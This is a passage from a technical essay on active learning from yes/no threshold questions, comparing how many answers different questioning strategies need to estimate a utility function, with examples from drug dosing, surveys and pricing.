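| 1 | 1,010,000 | 1,000,000 | none |

(In the last row, the extra 10,000 appears because the formula charges the cost of a skip for every input, including those the learner asks about.)

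Dividing one cost by the other shows that skipping cuts the total by a factor of 1/(ε + ρ), which can't exceed 1/ρ however accurate the estimate has to be. If a radiotherapy lab spends 15 minutes taking down a volunteer's profile and 25 hours running the experiment, ρ is 0.01, and skipping can't cut the lab's time by more than a factor of 100. Once ε is well below ρ, most of the cost comes from screening people who are then turned away, so the total cost grows as 1/ε³, as it does without skipping, even though the number of questions grows only as 1/ε².

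Inputs can also run out. If only M volunteers come forward, the formula m = 1/ε³ gives an error of about M^(−1/3). A passive learner that asks about all M volunteers reaches about the same error, so skipping doesn't improve the estimate, but it cuts the number of questions from M to about M^(2/3). With 1,000 volunteers and constants left out, both learners reach an error of about 0.1, but the learner that skips asks about 100 questions and the passive learner asks 1,000.

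### What the simulations found

Chen and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, using the utility function and uniform noise described earlier. They spread inputs evenly over the unit ball and gave every feature the same weight. They report the error as the length of ŵ − w plus the size of μ̂ − μ. This sum equals the utility error exactly, because the gap in utility is largest at an input of length 1 that lines up with the error in the weights.

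Chen and colleagues found that a passive learner with badly placed levels learned very little, so they let the learner without skipping run the same search for two nearly balanced levels. It then asked about every input that arrived, with half of its remaining questions at each level, and fitted a logistic regression to each half. Since both learners could adjust the level, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of skipping.

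The number of answers ranged from about 2^14 (16,384) to 2^24 (almost 17 million), and each result is an average over 200 runs. Chen and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of the number of answers and fitted straight lines. A slope of −0.5 means that the error falls as 1/√n, so the number of answers needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε². With a slope of −1/3, it grows as 1/ε³. The last two columns use each slope to calculate the factor by which the number of answers must grow to halve the error.

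| Features | Slope with skipping | Slope without skipping | Factor to halve the error, with skipping | Factor to halve the error, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.52 | −0.21 | 3.8 | 26 |
| 5 | −0.50 | −0.17 | 4.0 | 56 |
| 10 | −0.50 | −0.31 | 4.0 | 9 |

The slopes with skipping match the theorem closely. Without skipping, only the slope for ten features is near −1/3. The other two are much shallower, so the learner that doesn't skip did even worse than the passive lower bound requires.

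The number of features, d, mattered less than Theorem 1 allows. In runs with 3 to 30 features and 100,000, 500,000 or 2 million answers, the error with skipping grew roughly in proportion to d. For a fixed number of answers, the error ε would grow as d^(3/2) if the number of answers needed were proportional to d³/ε², and as d if it were proportional to d²/ε². The simulations therefore fit d²/ε² better, in line with the least-squares calculation. They don't test the theorem's whole method, though, because the learner did not move its two levels closer together as features were added.

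Chen and colleagues ran simulations with 500,000, 1 million and 2 million answers, varying the number of inputs the learner could see. When these ran out, the learner went back to asking about everything. The theory requires the number of skipped inputs per question to grow as 1/ε, but in the simulations the error had already dropped substantially when the learner skipped one input for every two it asked about.

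### Is the learner without skipping a fair comparison?

Part of the gap probably arises because both learners use logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. With uniform noise, the chance of a yes rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. A learner that asks about every input fits the wrong curve to the whole range, and more answers don't correct this.

The resulting bias can be calculated for two features. Because the inputs are perfectly even, the fitted direction is right in the long run. But at the levels used here, the fitted intercepts end up about 0.8% too far from the centre. This widens the gap between them by the same proportion, so the estimated length of w approaches 1.984 instead of 2. The utility error levels off at about 0.016, however many answers the learner collects.

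If an error first falls as 1/√n and then levels off, fitting a single straight line to it gives a shallow slope. The reported slope of −0.21 may therefore reflect the mismatch between the logistic curve and the noise curve more than the value of skipping. The learner that skips also uses logistic regression, but the mismatch and the resulting bias shrink as its band narrows. The early gain from skipping one input in three could partly have the same cause, since the first inputs skipped are far from the boundary, where the two curves differ.

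Protection against a wrong curve is useful because nobody knows the exact shape of the noise in a doctor's answers. But this advantage differs from the one in Theorem 1, and a more flexible curve might provide it without skipping. Chen and colleagues did not test a more flexible curve. They also did not run the learner without skipping on logistic noise, where its curve would have been correct.

### Far more answers than a person would give

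Even the smallest run used about 16,000 answers. People in the heart-transplant survey gave about 40 answers each. At that rate, a run would need around 410 people, and the learner would be estimating an average of their values instead of one person's. Chen and colleagues describe the number of trials in this kind of experiment as usually quite small.

Finding the levels could alone use up a realistic budget of questions. In the worked example in the previous section, the search took about 26,000 questions, more than the entire smallest run. This number depends heavily on the starting range. With B = 2.5 instead of 3, the search never tests a level very close to the balanced one and would take closer to 2,000 questions.

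Suppose the learner were told both levels at the start and could ask 500 questions about patients with two features. With the simulations' settings, the warm-up samples at the two levels would use about 410 of those questions, so the learner could choose the inputs for only the last 90 or so.

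## Does the saving depend on what is known about the noise?

If the doctor says yes to 2 mg for 98% of patients of a certain kind, those patients are far from the boundary, and a learner that can skip inputs doesn't ask about them. But if the learner knows exactly how the doctor's answers become more reliable with distance from the boundary, it can also use the 98% to work out how far away those patients are. Every answer then helps to measure v, and skipping loses most of its advantage.

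### Two conditions on the noise

The Massart condition requires some c > 0 such that the more likely answer to every question has probability at least 1/2 + c, however close the input is to the boundary. A doctor who has exactly v(x) in mind four times out of five, and a random dose otherwise, meets the condition with c = 0.3. A doctor who never errs meets it with c = 1/2.

A doctor whose dose varies smoothly around v(x) violates the Massart condition, because the chance of a yes approaches one half at the boundary. Chen and colleagues note that a learner can succeed with about log(1/ε) questions only if the answers are error-free or meet this condition.

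The Tsybakov condition allows answers arbitrarily close to a coin flip but limits how common they are. In the form that Li and Zhang use, the share of inputs whose chance of a yes is within t of one half must be at most

A · t^(α/(1−α))

for some constant A. With α = 1/2 the exponent is 1, so halving t halves the allowed share. This is the straight-line case, and it includes logistic noise. As α approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, nearly random answers disappear, and the condition turns into Massart's.

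To reach an excess error of e, a passive learner needs about 1/e^(2−α) answers and a learner that picks its inputs about 1/e^(2−2α). The excess error of an estimate with utility error ε is of order ε^(1/α). Substituting it gives the entries for the first three kinds of noise below, without logarithmic factors or the number of features, for a balanced question:

| Answers | Condition | Asking about every input | Skipping |
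|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | Massart, c = 1/2 | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| Constant chance of a mistake | Massart, c < 1/2 | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| Fade to a coin flip, shape unknown | Tsybakov, α = 1/2 | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² |
| Fade to a coin flip, shape known (such as logistic) | Tsybakov, α = 1/2 | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |

Both kinds of fading noise have the same α, but their passive rates differ. The Tsybakov condition describes how many answers are uncertain, not whether the learner knows the noise curve. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023) point out in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* that for logistic noise the condition improves bounds on excess error but not on the error in the weights. They also warn that the usual lower bounds from classification theory don't directly apply to logistic noise, because the examples used to prove them generally don't fit that model. Chen and colleagues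 took their passive lower bound from classification theory.

### How much one answer reveals

Let z be an input's margin in units of the noise scale, so z = (v(x) − b)/s. With logistic noise, the chance of a yes is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A small change h in z changes this chance by p(1 − p)·h, because p(1 − p) is the slope of the logistic curve. The variance of a single yes/no answer is also p(1 − p). The Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer pins down z, is the squared slope divided by the variance:

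(p(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p)) = p(1 − p).

After n answers at the same margin, the standard error of z is 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). In the warfarin example, s is 0.5 mg, so an error of 0.1 mg in the dose is an error of 0.2 in z. At the boundary, where p(1 − p) is 0.25, the learner needs 100 answers to reduce the standard error to 0.2. At a margin of 4, such as when asking about 0.6 mg for a patient whose average dose is 2.6 mg, p(1 − p) is about 0.018 and the learner needs about 1,400 answers.

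| Margin z | Chance of "yes" | Information about v at that input | Information about the scale of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.28 |

The last column is z²·p(1 − p). It applies to a learner that knows s and estimates the length of w from answers at a single level. Such a learner gets no information about the length from questions at the boundary, because stretching v does not move the boundary. The most informative patients are 2.4 noise scales from the boundary, and a patient at a margin of 4 is more useful than one at a margin of 1.

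A learner that doesn't know the shape of the noise distribution can't use distant answers in this way. Suppose the chance of a yes rises by 0.5 per milligram at the boundary, whether the noise is logistic, normal or uniform. If the doctor says yes 98.2% of the time, the patient's average dose is 2.0 mg above the level with logistic noise, 1.7 mg with normal noise and 0.96 mg with uniform noise.

### Maximum likelihood

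To combine answers at different margins, the learner can use maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the answers it received most probable. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of this method for comparison questions with logistic noise. Leaving out a small correction term, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ

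error ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

The error is the root-mean-square error in the estimated utility gap over the pairs the learner asked about. C is a constant, and γ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest utility the model allows. The bound holds whether or not the learner chooses its questions, so a passive learner gets an error of order 1/√n and needs about 1/ε² answers for an error of ε.

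The bound's dependence on γ is pessimistic, because it treats every answer as being as uninformative as one at that extreme margin. If the margin is 4, γ² is about 200 times smaller than at the boundary, so the bound guarantees the same precision only after about 200 times as many answers. Another theorem in the paper shows that long-run precision depends instead on the average information in the answers.

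A small average error doesn't guarantee a small error in the weights, so Ge and colleagues also require the questions to vary enough in every direction. If inputs are spread evenly over the unit ball, the error at the worst input is about √d times the average error. Keeping the error within ε at every input therefore takes about d²/ε² answers, the same number as for least squares with numerical answers.

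Ge and colleagues' Theorem 7 extends the bound to other known noise. If F(z) is the chance of a yes at margin z, the theorem requires

F′(z)² − F″(z)·F(z) ≥ γ for all z, with γ > 0.

No noise distribution satisfies this condition if it is read literally, because F has to level off as z grows. For the logistic curve, the left side is p³(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as z moves far from zero in either direction. The condition makes sense if it covers only margins that can occur. In Ge and colleagues' setting, no two options differ by more than 1 in utility, so with a noise scale of 1 the left side stays above 0.014.

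### What selection still saves

Hsu and Mazumdar work out how the passive count depends on the amount of noise. Their inputs follow a normal distribution, the boundary passes through the centre, and a number β says how quickly answers become reliable away from it. To find the direction of w to within ε, a passive learner needs, up to logarithmic factors,

- d/(β²ε²) answers if β is below about 1;
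- d/(βε²) answers if β is between about 1 and 1/ε;
- d/ε answers if β is above about 1/ε.

The middle case follows from counting useful answers. Only about 1/β of the inputs are close enough to the boundary to have uncertain answers, and each of those answers carries information of order β² about the direction. A learner that skipped all the other inputs would need about d/(β²ε²) answers, a factor of β fewer than one that skipped none. Once β passes 1/ε, the uncertain strip is narrower than the allowed error and the answers are effectively error-free.

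The saving for a given β doesn't grow as ε shrinks. On the disc described earlier, but with logistic noise, asking only near the boundary reduces the number of answers needed for the direction by these factors:

| Margin at the edge of the disc, in noise scales | Saving from asking only near the boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 39 |

For a very consistent doctor the saving is large, although the rate is 1/ε² either way.

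With uniform noise on [−1, 1], as on the original disc, skipping saves nothing if the learner knows the noise distribution. The information in an answer is then 1/(1 − t²), where t is the distance from the boundary. It is lowest at the boundary and about five times as high at t = 0.9, where a "no" is rare and very informative. The information about the direction averages 1/3 per answer over the disc, exactly the same as for questions near the boundary.

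Uniform noise can make the passive rate better than 1/ε². *Current status linear regression* (Groeneboom and Hendrickx, 2016) gives an example in which the information is infinite, and in its simulations the error seemed to fall faster than 1/√n.

Knowing the curve does not help where the curve is flat. In *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026), the answers are numbers that equal zero for all but a share p of inputs and rise linearly on the rest. A learner that has to choose from m random inputs needs at least d/(p log m) answers, up to logarithmic factors, even if it knows this shape and the answers are error-free.

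### Learning the weights without knowing the curve

A passive learner that doesn't know the shape can still look for the boundary that predicts the most answers correctly. Detecting an angle of ε this way takes on the order of 1/ε³ answers, as with the tilted line on the disc.

A learner can find the direction of w without counting mistakes. If inputs are spread symmetrically around the centre, it can score each yes as +1 and each no as −1, multiply each input vector by its score, and average the results. Components at right angles to w cancel out, because they are equally likely to point either way whatever the answer, and only the component along w remains. This works for any shape of noise, and Hsu and Mazumdar report that it needs about d/ε² answers when β is at least 1.

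On the noisy disc, the angle found this way has a standard error of about 2/√n after n answers, so a tilt of 0.1 reaches two standard errors after about 1,600 answers. Comparing the accuracy of two classifiers instead takes 113,000 answers. Maximum likelihood with the correct noise curve would need about 1,200.

Real patients aren't spread symmetrically, so Groeneboom and Hendrickx use a different method. They study threshold questions with randomly drawn levels and noise whose distribution is unknown but the same for every input. If the learner's weights are right, the answers to questions with the same estimated gap between v(x) and b should be unrelated to the patients' features. Suppose the learner underestimates how much age reduces the dose. Among patients with the same estimated gap, the older ones will get fewer yeses, and the learner can adjust the weight on age until this pattern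 disappears. Questions at every margin help with this check unless their answers are certain.

Their Theorem 4.1 proves that the error in the weights then falls as 1/√n if the noise and the inputs have smooth enough distributions. This covers the length of the weight vector as well as its direction, because the levels vary. The error in the estimated noise curve falls more slowly, as n^(−1/3). In simulations with one feature and 10,000 runs at each sample size, the standard error of the weight fell by a factor of 4.7 between 1,000 and 20,000 answers. A 1/√n rate would give a factor of 4.5, and an n^(−1/3) rate would give 2.7.

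In that example, a learner that knows the noise distribution gets four times as much information about the weight per answer as one that doesn't (26.4 against 6.6). But knowing the distribution there also means knowing the intercept, and the whole difference comes from that. A learner that knows the distribution's shape but not the intercept also gets 6.6. Not knowing the shape loses no further information in this example because the feature has the same distribution at every margin.

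### The intercept is the hard part

How hard the intercept is to learn depends on whether v(x) means the doctor's average dose or the median dose. For the average, a simple passive method using random levels works without any knowledge of the noise. Suppose the doctor's doses always lie between 0 and 6 mg, and the learner draws each level uniformly at random from that range. A doctor with 2.6 mg in mind says yes to 2.6/6, or 43%, of the levels. If the learner counts each yes as 6 mg and each no as 0, the average of these numbers is the doctor's average dose. Least squares on these numbers estimates the weights and the intercept with about 1/ε² answers, even if the doctor is less consistent about some patients than others.

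The method is wasteful because each answer has a standard deviation of about 3 mg. Finding the average dose for one type of patient to within 0.1 mg takes about 880 answers, compared with 100 at the best level.

Groeneboom and Hendrickx's Theorem 5.1 gives the same 1/√n rate for an intercept defined by the mean of the noise, if the questions cover the whole range over which the doctor's answers are uncertain.

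Chen and colleagues define v through the median instead, because they assume only that the noise is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the noise is also symmetric, the mean and the median coincide, and a passive learner can estimate all of v with about 1/ε² answers. If the noise may be skewed, the learner has to find the point where an unknown curve crosses one half. The counting argument for a single threshold then applies, so estimating the intercept takes about 1/ε³ answers.

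The passive rate in Chen and colleagues' model is 1/ε³ because their conditions allow skewed noise whose density may have jumps. If the density is smooth, averaging over answers near the crossing point reduces the number of questions to about 1/ε^2.5 or less.

The number of features also matters less than in the d/ε³ bound. With symmetrically spread inputs, learning the weights takes about d²/ε² answers and learning the intercept takes at most about 1/ε³. Ignoring constants, the intercept needs more answers than the weights only when ε is below 1/d², which is 0.01 for ten features. When ε is larger, a passive learner uses most of its answers to learn the weights, and skipping inputs doesn't improve the rate for those.

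### When the noise differs between inputs

A doctor may be consistent about typical patients and erratic about those with failing kidneys. Patients with the same v(x) can then have different chances of a yes, and the check that Groeneboom and Hendrickx use can give the wrong weights.

Economists study this problem as binary choice. In 1975 Manski proposed maximum score estimation, which chooses the weights that predict the most answers correctly. It requires only that the noise have a median of zero at every input. Kim and Pollard proved in 1990 that its error falls as n^(−1/3), so learning either the direction or the position of the boundary takes about 1/ε³ answers. In 1992 Horowitz replaced the count of correct predictions with a smooth version. When the distributions involved are smooth, its error falls as n^(−2/5) or faster, and can come close to n^(−1/2). Cosslett studied noise that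 is independent of the inputs. In 1983 he proved that maximum likelihood finds the right weights in the long run, up to their scale, even when it must also fit an unknown noise curve, but he did not establish a rate. Klein and Spady obtained the full n^(−1/2) rate for such noise in 1993, with a different estimator.

The fitting step in Chen and colleagues' algorithm also searches for the boundary with the fewest mistakes, so it is maximum score estimation inside a band. The step does not use their model's assumption that every input has the same noise. If that assumption fails and the learner can use only a fixed level, skipping is more valuable, because without smoothness a passive learner then has no faster way to find the weights.

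### Choosing questions without knowing the curve

Researchers have recently studied how few answers a learner needs when it has to fit the weights and the curve together. This kind of model is called a single-index model, and the curve that turns w·x into an expected answer is its link. The learner has a list of N inputs and can request the answer to any of them.

*Near-optimal Active Regression of Single-Index Models* (Li, 2025) covers the case in which the learner knows the link. *Active Regression for Single-Index Models with Unknown Link Functions* (In, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement and assumes only that the link never rises or falls faster than a fixed rate. For squared error, about d/ε² answers are enough in both cases, with extra factors of log N when the link is unknown. Here ε is the allowed excess squared error, relative to the best possible fit plus a term for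 the size of w·x.

The learner picks its questions before it receives any answers. It gives each input a score, called a Lewis weight, that is high if few other inputs resemble it, and samples inputs with probability proportional to their scores. It then fits the utility weights and the link to the answers. The saving comes from leaving out redundant inputs, whether or not they are near the boundary.

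The guarantee covers how well the model fits the answers, not how close its weights are to the true ones. Even the best fit to yes/no answers has a large squared error, because individual answers are random. If a model's squared error exceeds that of the best fit by ε, its predicted chance of a yes can still be off by about √ε on average. Guaranteeing that chance to within η takes about d/η⁴ answers, more than the passive methods above need for the weights. More answers are needed because the guarantee also covers answers that follow no curve at all, whereas those methods assume the model of the doctor is correct.

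## Is skipping still useful when the question can be fitted to each input?

Skipping saves answers because most arriving patients are far from the boundary. But the boundary depends on the dose level. If the learner can choose the level for each patient, asking about 2 mg for one and 4 mg for the next, it can put any patient near the boundary instead of waiting for borderline patients to arrive.

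In Remark 3, Chen and colleagues consider a learner that can choose levels but must ask about every input. They expect it to need about as many answers as a passive learner.

### What Remark 3 takes for granted

If inputs are spread evenly over the unit ball, only a fraction of about ε lie within an angle ε of the boundary, so a batch of n inputs contains about nε informative ones. Changing the level only shifts the boundary sideways. Chen and colleagues argue that adjusting this one parameter out of many is unlikely to bring a randomly drawn input arbitrarily close to an unknown boundary.

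This is right if the learner must fix the level b before it sees the input, because most inputs will then be far from the boundary wherever it lies. In their model, however, the learner sees x first and then chooses b, so it can make the relevant distance, |v(x) − b|, small for any x by setting b to its current estimate v̂(x). The distance is then |v(x) − v̂(x)|, which shrinks as the estimate improves.

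With two features, we can picture each input as a point on a table and the level as a height above it. The utility function is a tilted flat sheet over the table, and the doctor is equally likely to say yes or no when the level matches the height of the sheet. A fixed level is a horizontal plane that meets the sheet along a single line, so only inputs under that line are borderline. A learner that can choose the level for each input can make any input borderline.

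Remark 3 is cautiously worded and given without proof, and Theorem 1 doesn't depend on it. But it affects how much we can conclude about skipping from the theorem. In both of the paper's motivating examples, the learner can fit the level to the input. The lab recommends a dose after reading a volunteer's profile, and the hired expert judges an estimate made for the specific task.

### Asking at the current estimate

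Write the utility function as v(x) = θ·x̃, where x̃ is the input with a 1 added at the end and θ contains the weights and −μ. The learner keeps an estimate θ̂. For each patient it asks whether the dose is at least θ̂·x̃, and then updates:

- after a yes, θ̂ becomes θ̂ + γx̃;
- after a no, θ̂ becomes θ̂ − γx̃.

Here γ is a small step size. Suppose γ is 0.1 and the patient has x = (0.6, −0.3). A "no" answer lowers the first weight by 0.06, raises the second by 0.03 and lowers the constant term by 0.1, so the estimate for this patient falls by 0.145.

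This procedure is stochastic gradient descent on the absolute error |u − θ̂·x̃|, where u is the dose the doctor has in mind. Gradient descent repeatedly moves θ̂ in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For the absolute error, that direction is x̃ if u is above θ̂·x̃ and −x̃ if it is below, however large the gap. (If the two are equal, the error has a kink and either direction, called a subgradient, will do.) The yes/no answer gives the direction, so a learner that saw u itself would take the same step. With squared error, the step would also depend on the size of the gap.

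Chen and colleagues define v as the median, which is where the average absolute error is smallest. The method therefore works with skewed noise, which made the intercept hard to learn at a fixed level. The noise can also differ between patients, as long as its median is zero for each.

To see how fast the estimate improves, let Δ = θ − θ̂ be its error. One update changes the squared length of Δ by

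−2γ·s·(Δ·x̃) + γ²‖x̃‖²,

where s is +1 for a yes and −1 for a no. If the noise is uniform on [−1, 1], the average of s for a given patient is exactly Δ·x̃, provided that the estimate for that patient is off by less than 1. On average, the first term therefore reduces the squared error by 2γ(Δ·x̃)², while the second adds a little random error.

If five features are spread evenly over the unit ball, the average square of each is 1/7, so (Δ·x̃)² averages at least ‖Δ‖²/7, and ‖x̃‖² averages 12/7. With a step size of 7/t at question t, the two terms balance when the mean squared error is about 84/n after n answers.

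Averaging the successive estimates does better. Polyak and Juditsky proved in 1992 that, with suitably decreasing steps, the average reaches the best long-run precision that this kind of procedure allows. Each answer is then worth as much as a direct measurement of v(x) with a noise variance of 1. This gives a variance of 7/n for each weight and 1/n for the intercept:

5 × 7/n + 1/n = 36/n.

For d features the total is (d + 1)²/n, so reaching an error of ε takes about d²/ε² answers. This matches the rate for least squares when the doctor names every dose. The learner skips nobody, so it needs only as many inputs as answers, whereas the number of inputs in Theorem 1 grows as 1/ε³. With 1,000 volunteers, the error is about 0.03, compared with 0.1 under Theorem 1, ignoring constants.

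The number of answers needed is still large for one person. After 40 answers, about as many as each participant in the heart-transplant survey gave, the formula gives a typical error of 0.95, nearly as large as the noise.

### Active labeling

In *Active Labeling*, Cabannes, Bach and colleagues (2022) study a more general form of this method, in which the unknown value can be a list of numbers instead of a single dose. In their streaming version, the learner asks one question about each input and never returns to it. They suggest that this also protects privacy, since some people would rather give a range for their salary than the exact figure.

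Their Theorem 1 covers a learner with a budget of T questions that uses a constant step size and averages its estimates. For a single number, the average absolute error exceeds the smallest possible one by at most

κM/√T,

where κ² bounds the average squared length of x̃ and M bounds the length of θ. Theorem 2 shows that even a learner that sees all T values can't improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

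Neither theorem gives the 36/n result. When θ̂ is close to the true θ, the excess absolute error grows as the square of the error in θ̂, so Theorem 1 alone guarantees only that the error in θ̂ falls as T^(−1/4). The faster rate requires the noise to have a positive density around its median. Chen and colleagues assume this in A3, but Cabannes and colleagues do not.

Cabannes and colleagues reconstructed a sine curve from 30 noiseless yes/no answers. The reconstruction was much closer to the true curve when the learner asked about its current estimate than when it asked about levels drawn from a normal distribution. Cabannes's thesis, *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Active Labeling* (2022), includes the same work and reports that the error, averaged over 100 runs, fell at about the predicted rate of 1/√T.

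The thesis also considers a simpler plan, in which the learner bisects each person's value with several questions and then runs an ordinary regression. This plan is worse by a factor of only about √(log T), but it assumes that the value stays the same from one question to the next. *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire* found that when economists ask survey respondents a second yes/no question, the values behind the two answers are highly correlated but not identical, and that treating them as identical can severely distort the results.

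### What skipping can still add

The next table compares several ways of asking questions in the five-feature problem. The noise is uniform on [−1, 1] and the weights have a total length of 2, as in the simulations by Chen and colleagues. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, and the figures hold for large n.

| Method | Mean squared error | Answers for a typical error of 0.1 |
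|---|---|---|
| Doctor names every dose | 12/n | 1,200 |
| Fitted levels, no skipping | 36/n | 3,600 |
| Fitted levels, only inputs at the edge of the ball | 26/n | 2,600 |
| Two fixed levels 0.5 apart, only inputs exactly on the boundary | 89/n | 8,900 |

The last row is an idealised version of the algorithm by Chen and colleagues. It uses the largest gap between levels that their simulations allowed and doesn't count the answers used in the search or the warm-up. It still needs about 2.5 times as many answers as fitted levels without skipping. Most of the difference comes from the length of w. When the two levels are close together, all the borderline inputs have similar utilities, so they reveal little about how steeply v rises. With fitted levels, patients with very different doses are borderline, so the answers show the slope directly and the separate two-level calculation is unnecessary.

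Skipping can still improve on fitted levels because answers about patients near the centre of the ball reveal little about the weights. If the learner asks only about the outermost 23% of patients, it needs about a quarter fewer answers but must see more than three times as many patients. When patients are spread evenly and every question is borderline, no selection rule can reduce the number of answers by more than a factor of (d + 1)²/(d² + 1), which is 1.8 for two features and 1.2 for ten, however small ε is.

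The saving can be much larger if many patients are nearly identical. Suppose creatinine is the same for 99% of patients and varies only among the 1% with failing kidneys. A learner that asks about every patient uses almost all its questions on patients who reveal nothing about the weight on creatinine. Skipping most of those patients could reduce the number of answers needed to learn that weight by a factor of up to 100.

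Chen and colleagues motivate skipping with this kind of redundancy, describing a lab that turns away volunteers who resemble someone it has already tested. But their algorithm asks about any input close enough to the current boundary, even one that closely resembles an earlier input, and it skips an unusual patient who is far from the boundary.

### When the answers contain no mistakes

Without noise, fitting a level to each arriving input is called contextual search. In the usual version, the learner can't skip, and an adversary may choose the inputs. The learner guesses a value for each input and finds out whether the guess was too high.

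Suppose there are two weights, each between 0 and 1, and no intercept. For x = (0.6, 0.8), the utility could be anything from 0 to 1.4. The learner asks whether it is above 0.7, and either answer rules out half of the possible weight vectors. The next input gives a different range, and the learner can ask about a new level within it.

Chen and colleagues summarise two results from 2018. Lobel and colleagues proved that a learner can keep its guess within ε on all but O(d log(d/ε)) inputs, however many arrive, and that this bound is close to the best possible. Leme and Schneider proved that a learner can keep its total absolute error over all inputs below a fixed polynomial in d.

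Skipping is still useful when an adversary chooses the inputs. The adversary can keep sending inputs whose values the learner already knows, and skipping would save all those questions. If inputs are spread evenly over the ball, few are redundant, so about d log(d/ε) answers should be enough even without skipping. Fitting the level to each input also avoids the lower bound for rare yeses, because the learner never has to ask a question that nearly always gets a no.

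### Drawing the level at random

The random-level method described earlier doesn't skip inputs either, and its levels don't depend on earlier answers. It scores each no as 0 and each yes as the top of the range, then runs least squares on those scores.

In *Policy Optimization Using Semi-parametric Models for Dynamic Pricing*, Fan, Guo and Yu (2021) use this method to learn what buyers will pay. They assume that valuations stay within a known range and that the noise averages zero. If the noise is unbounded but has thin tails, they widen the range slowly as the number of answers grows.

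They also show that the levels must be uniformly distributed if the score depends only on the answer. The average score is then a constant plus a multiple of the chance that b falls below u, and it equals u for every u only if that chance rises linearly with u.

If the score may also depend on the level, other distributions work. Suppose the learner draws b with a known density h(b) that is positive over the whole range, and scores a yes as 1/h(b). The average score for a dose of u is

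∫₀ᵘ (1/h(b)) × h(b) db = u.

The learner can therefore ask more often about plausible doses without biasing the estimate.

Random levels make each answer less informative than fitted levels do. With uniform levels over a range of length B, the score for an input with average value v, measured from the bottom of the range, has variance v(B − v), which is at most B²/4. The valuations in Chen and colleagues' simulated problem cover a range of length 6, so the variance can reach 9, compared with 1 for fitted levels. A learner with random levels therefore needs up to nine times as many answers. For the five-feature case, the mean squared error is about 302/n, so reaching a typical error of 0.1 takes about 30,000 answers, compared with 3,600 for fitted levels.

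Fan and colleagues prove a bound for this regression with the same 1/√n rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, but with much larger constants. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 here by their Lemma 4.1 would take several billion answers.

Most of this disadvantage disappears if the learner narrows the range as it goes, which Fan and colleagues recommend in practice. The learner can also centre the range on each patient's estimated dose. Once the estimate is within 0.5 of v(x) everywhere, levels within 1.5 of the estimate cover every possible dose, and the variance is at most 2.25. As the range shrinks towards a length of 2, the variance approaches 1, the same as for fitted levels.

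### Random levels in surveys and shops

Random or preset levels are common in surveys that ask what people would pay for something with no market price, such as the wind-farm survey described at the start. Lewbel, McFadden and Linton (2011), in *Estimating features of a distribution from binomial data*, study the general problem, in which the designers of an experiment set the thresholds and see only whether a hidden value exceeds them. They apply their work to a survey of how much households would pay to save about 50,000 seabirds a year from offshore oil spills, which Lewbel, Linton and McFadden (2003) describe in *Estimating Conditional Moments of a Survival Curve from Interval-Censored Data*.

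In an earlier survey of recreational fishermen, researchers used maximum likelihood to estimate both the weights and the size of the noise from differences between the thresholds. *Efficient estimation methods for closed-ended contingent valuation surveys* describes the method. If everyone had received the same threshold, the answers would not have determined the weights in units of money.

A survey can offer implausible amounts with little harm, but a shop that sets prices at random loses sales when the price is too high and revenue when it is too low. Fan and colleagues therefore divide the sales into episodes, each twice as long as the last. The seller sets random prices at the start of each episode, updates its estimates, and then charges the price it expects to earn the most. With five features and noise whose distribution function is twice differentiable, their rule sets random prices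 for about 2,300 sales in an episode of 10,000. Learning the weights alone would take fewer, but the best price also depends on the shape of the noise, which takes longer to learn.

In a radiotherapy trial, random levels could be dangerous if the lab gave the doses it asked about. Fitted levels are safer because they stay close to the learner's estimate of the right dose, although early estimates could be far off.

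### Composing the input

A learner that can invent inputs has even more freedom. Ge and colleagues give two algorithms for comparison questions, assuming the weights are non-negative and add up to one.

The first algorithm is for answers without mistakes. It tracks the weight vectors that fit the answers so far and constructs a pair of options that splits this set through the middle. Suppose a person choosing a flat cares about size and quiet. The first pair offers one unit of size in exchange for one unit of quiet, and accepting it means the weight on size is at least 0.5. The next pair offers one unit of size for three units of quiet, and accepting it means the weight is at least 0.75. The learner repeats this in every direction until the remaining weight vectors fit inside a small cube.

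With m features, finding the weights to within a distance of ε this way takes O(m log(√m/ε)) questions. For five features and ε = 0.01, 32 questions are enough if every cut is exact. The learner must be able to construct an option with any features it wants, at least approximately.

The second algorithm handles noise by repeating each question and following the majority answer if it is clear. If it isn't, the weights must be close to the dividing line, so the learner stops searching in that direction. The number of repetitions is of order 1/(p₀ − 1/2)², up to logarithmic factors, where p₀ is the chance of a correct answer at a margin of ε/√(m − 1).

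For smooth noise, p₀ − 1/2 is proportional to that margin, so each question needs about m/ε² repetitions. There are about m log(√m/ε) different questions, so the total is about m²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem's final bound omits the number of different questions, although the proof counts them. Choosing a level for each input that arrives has the same rate, so composing whole inputs does not improve the rate when answers become nearly random as the margin shrinks.

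With five features, an error of 0.1, a 5% chance of failure and logistic noise with a scale of 0.1, the proof requires about 1,500 repetitions of each of 16 questions. The learner can disguise the repetitions by asking about different flats each time, because in a linear model adding the same amount of size or quiet to both flats doesn't change the answer.

### What composed inputs can and can't do

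Questions about composed inputs, which computer scientists call membership queries, save the most when answers contain no mistakes and the level is fixed. *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (Kelner, 2020) gives a method for boundaries through the centre. The learner first asks about each feature alone to find the sign of its weight. The signs confine the weights to a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, and each further question cuts the simplex's longest edge in half.

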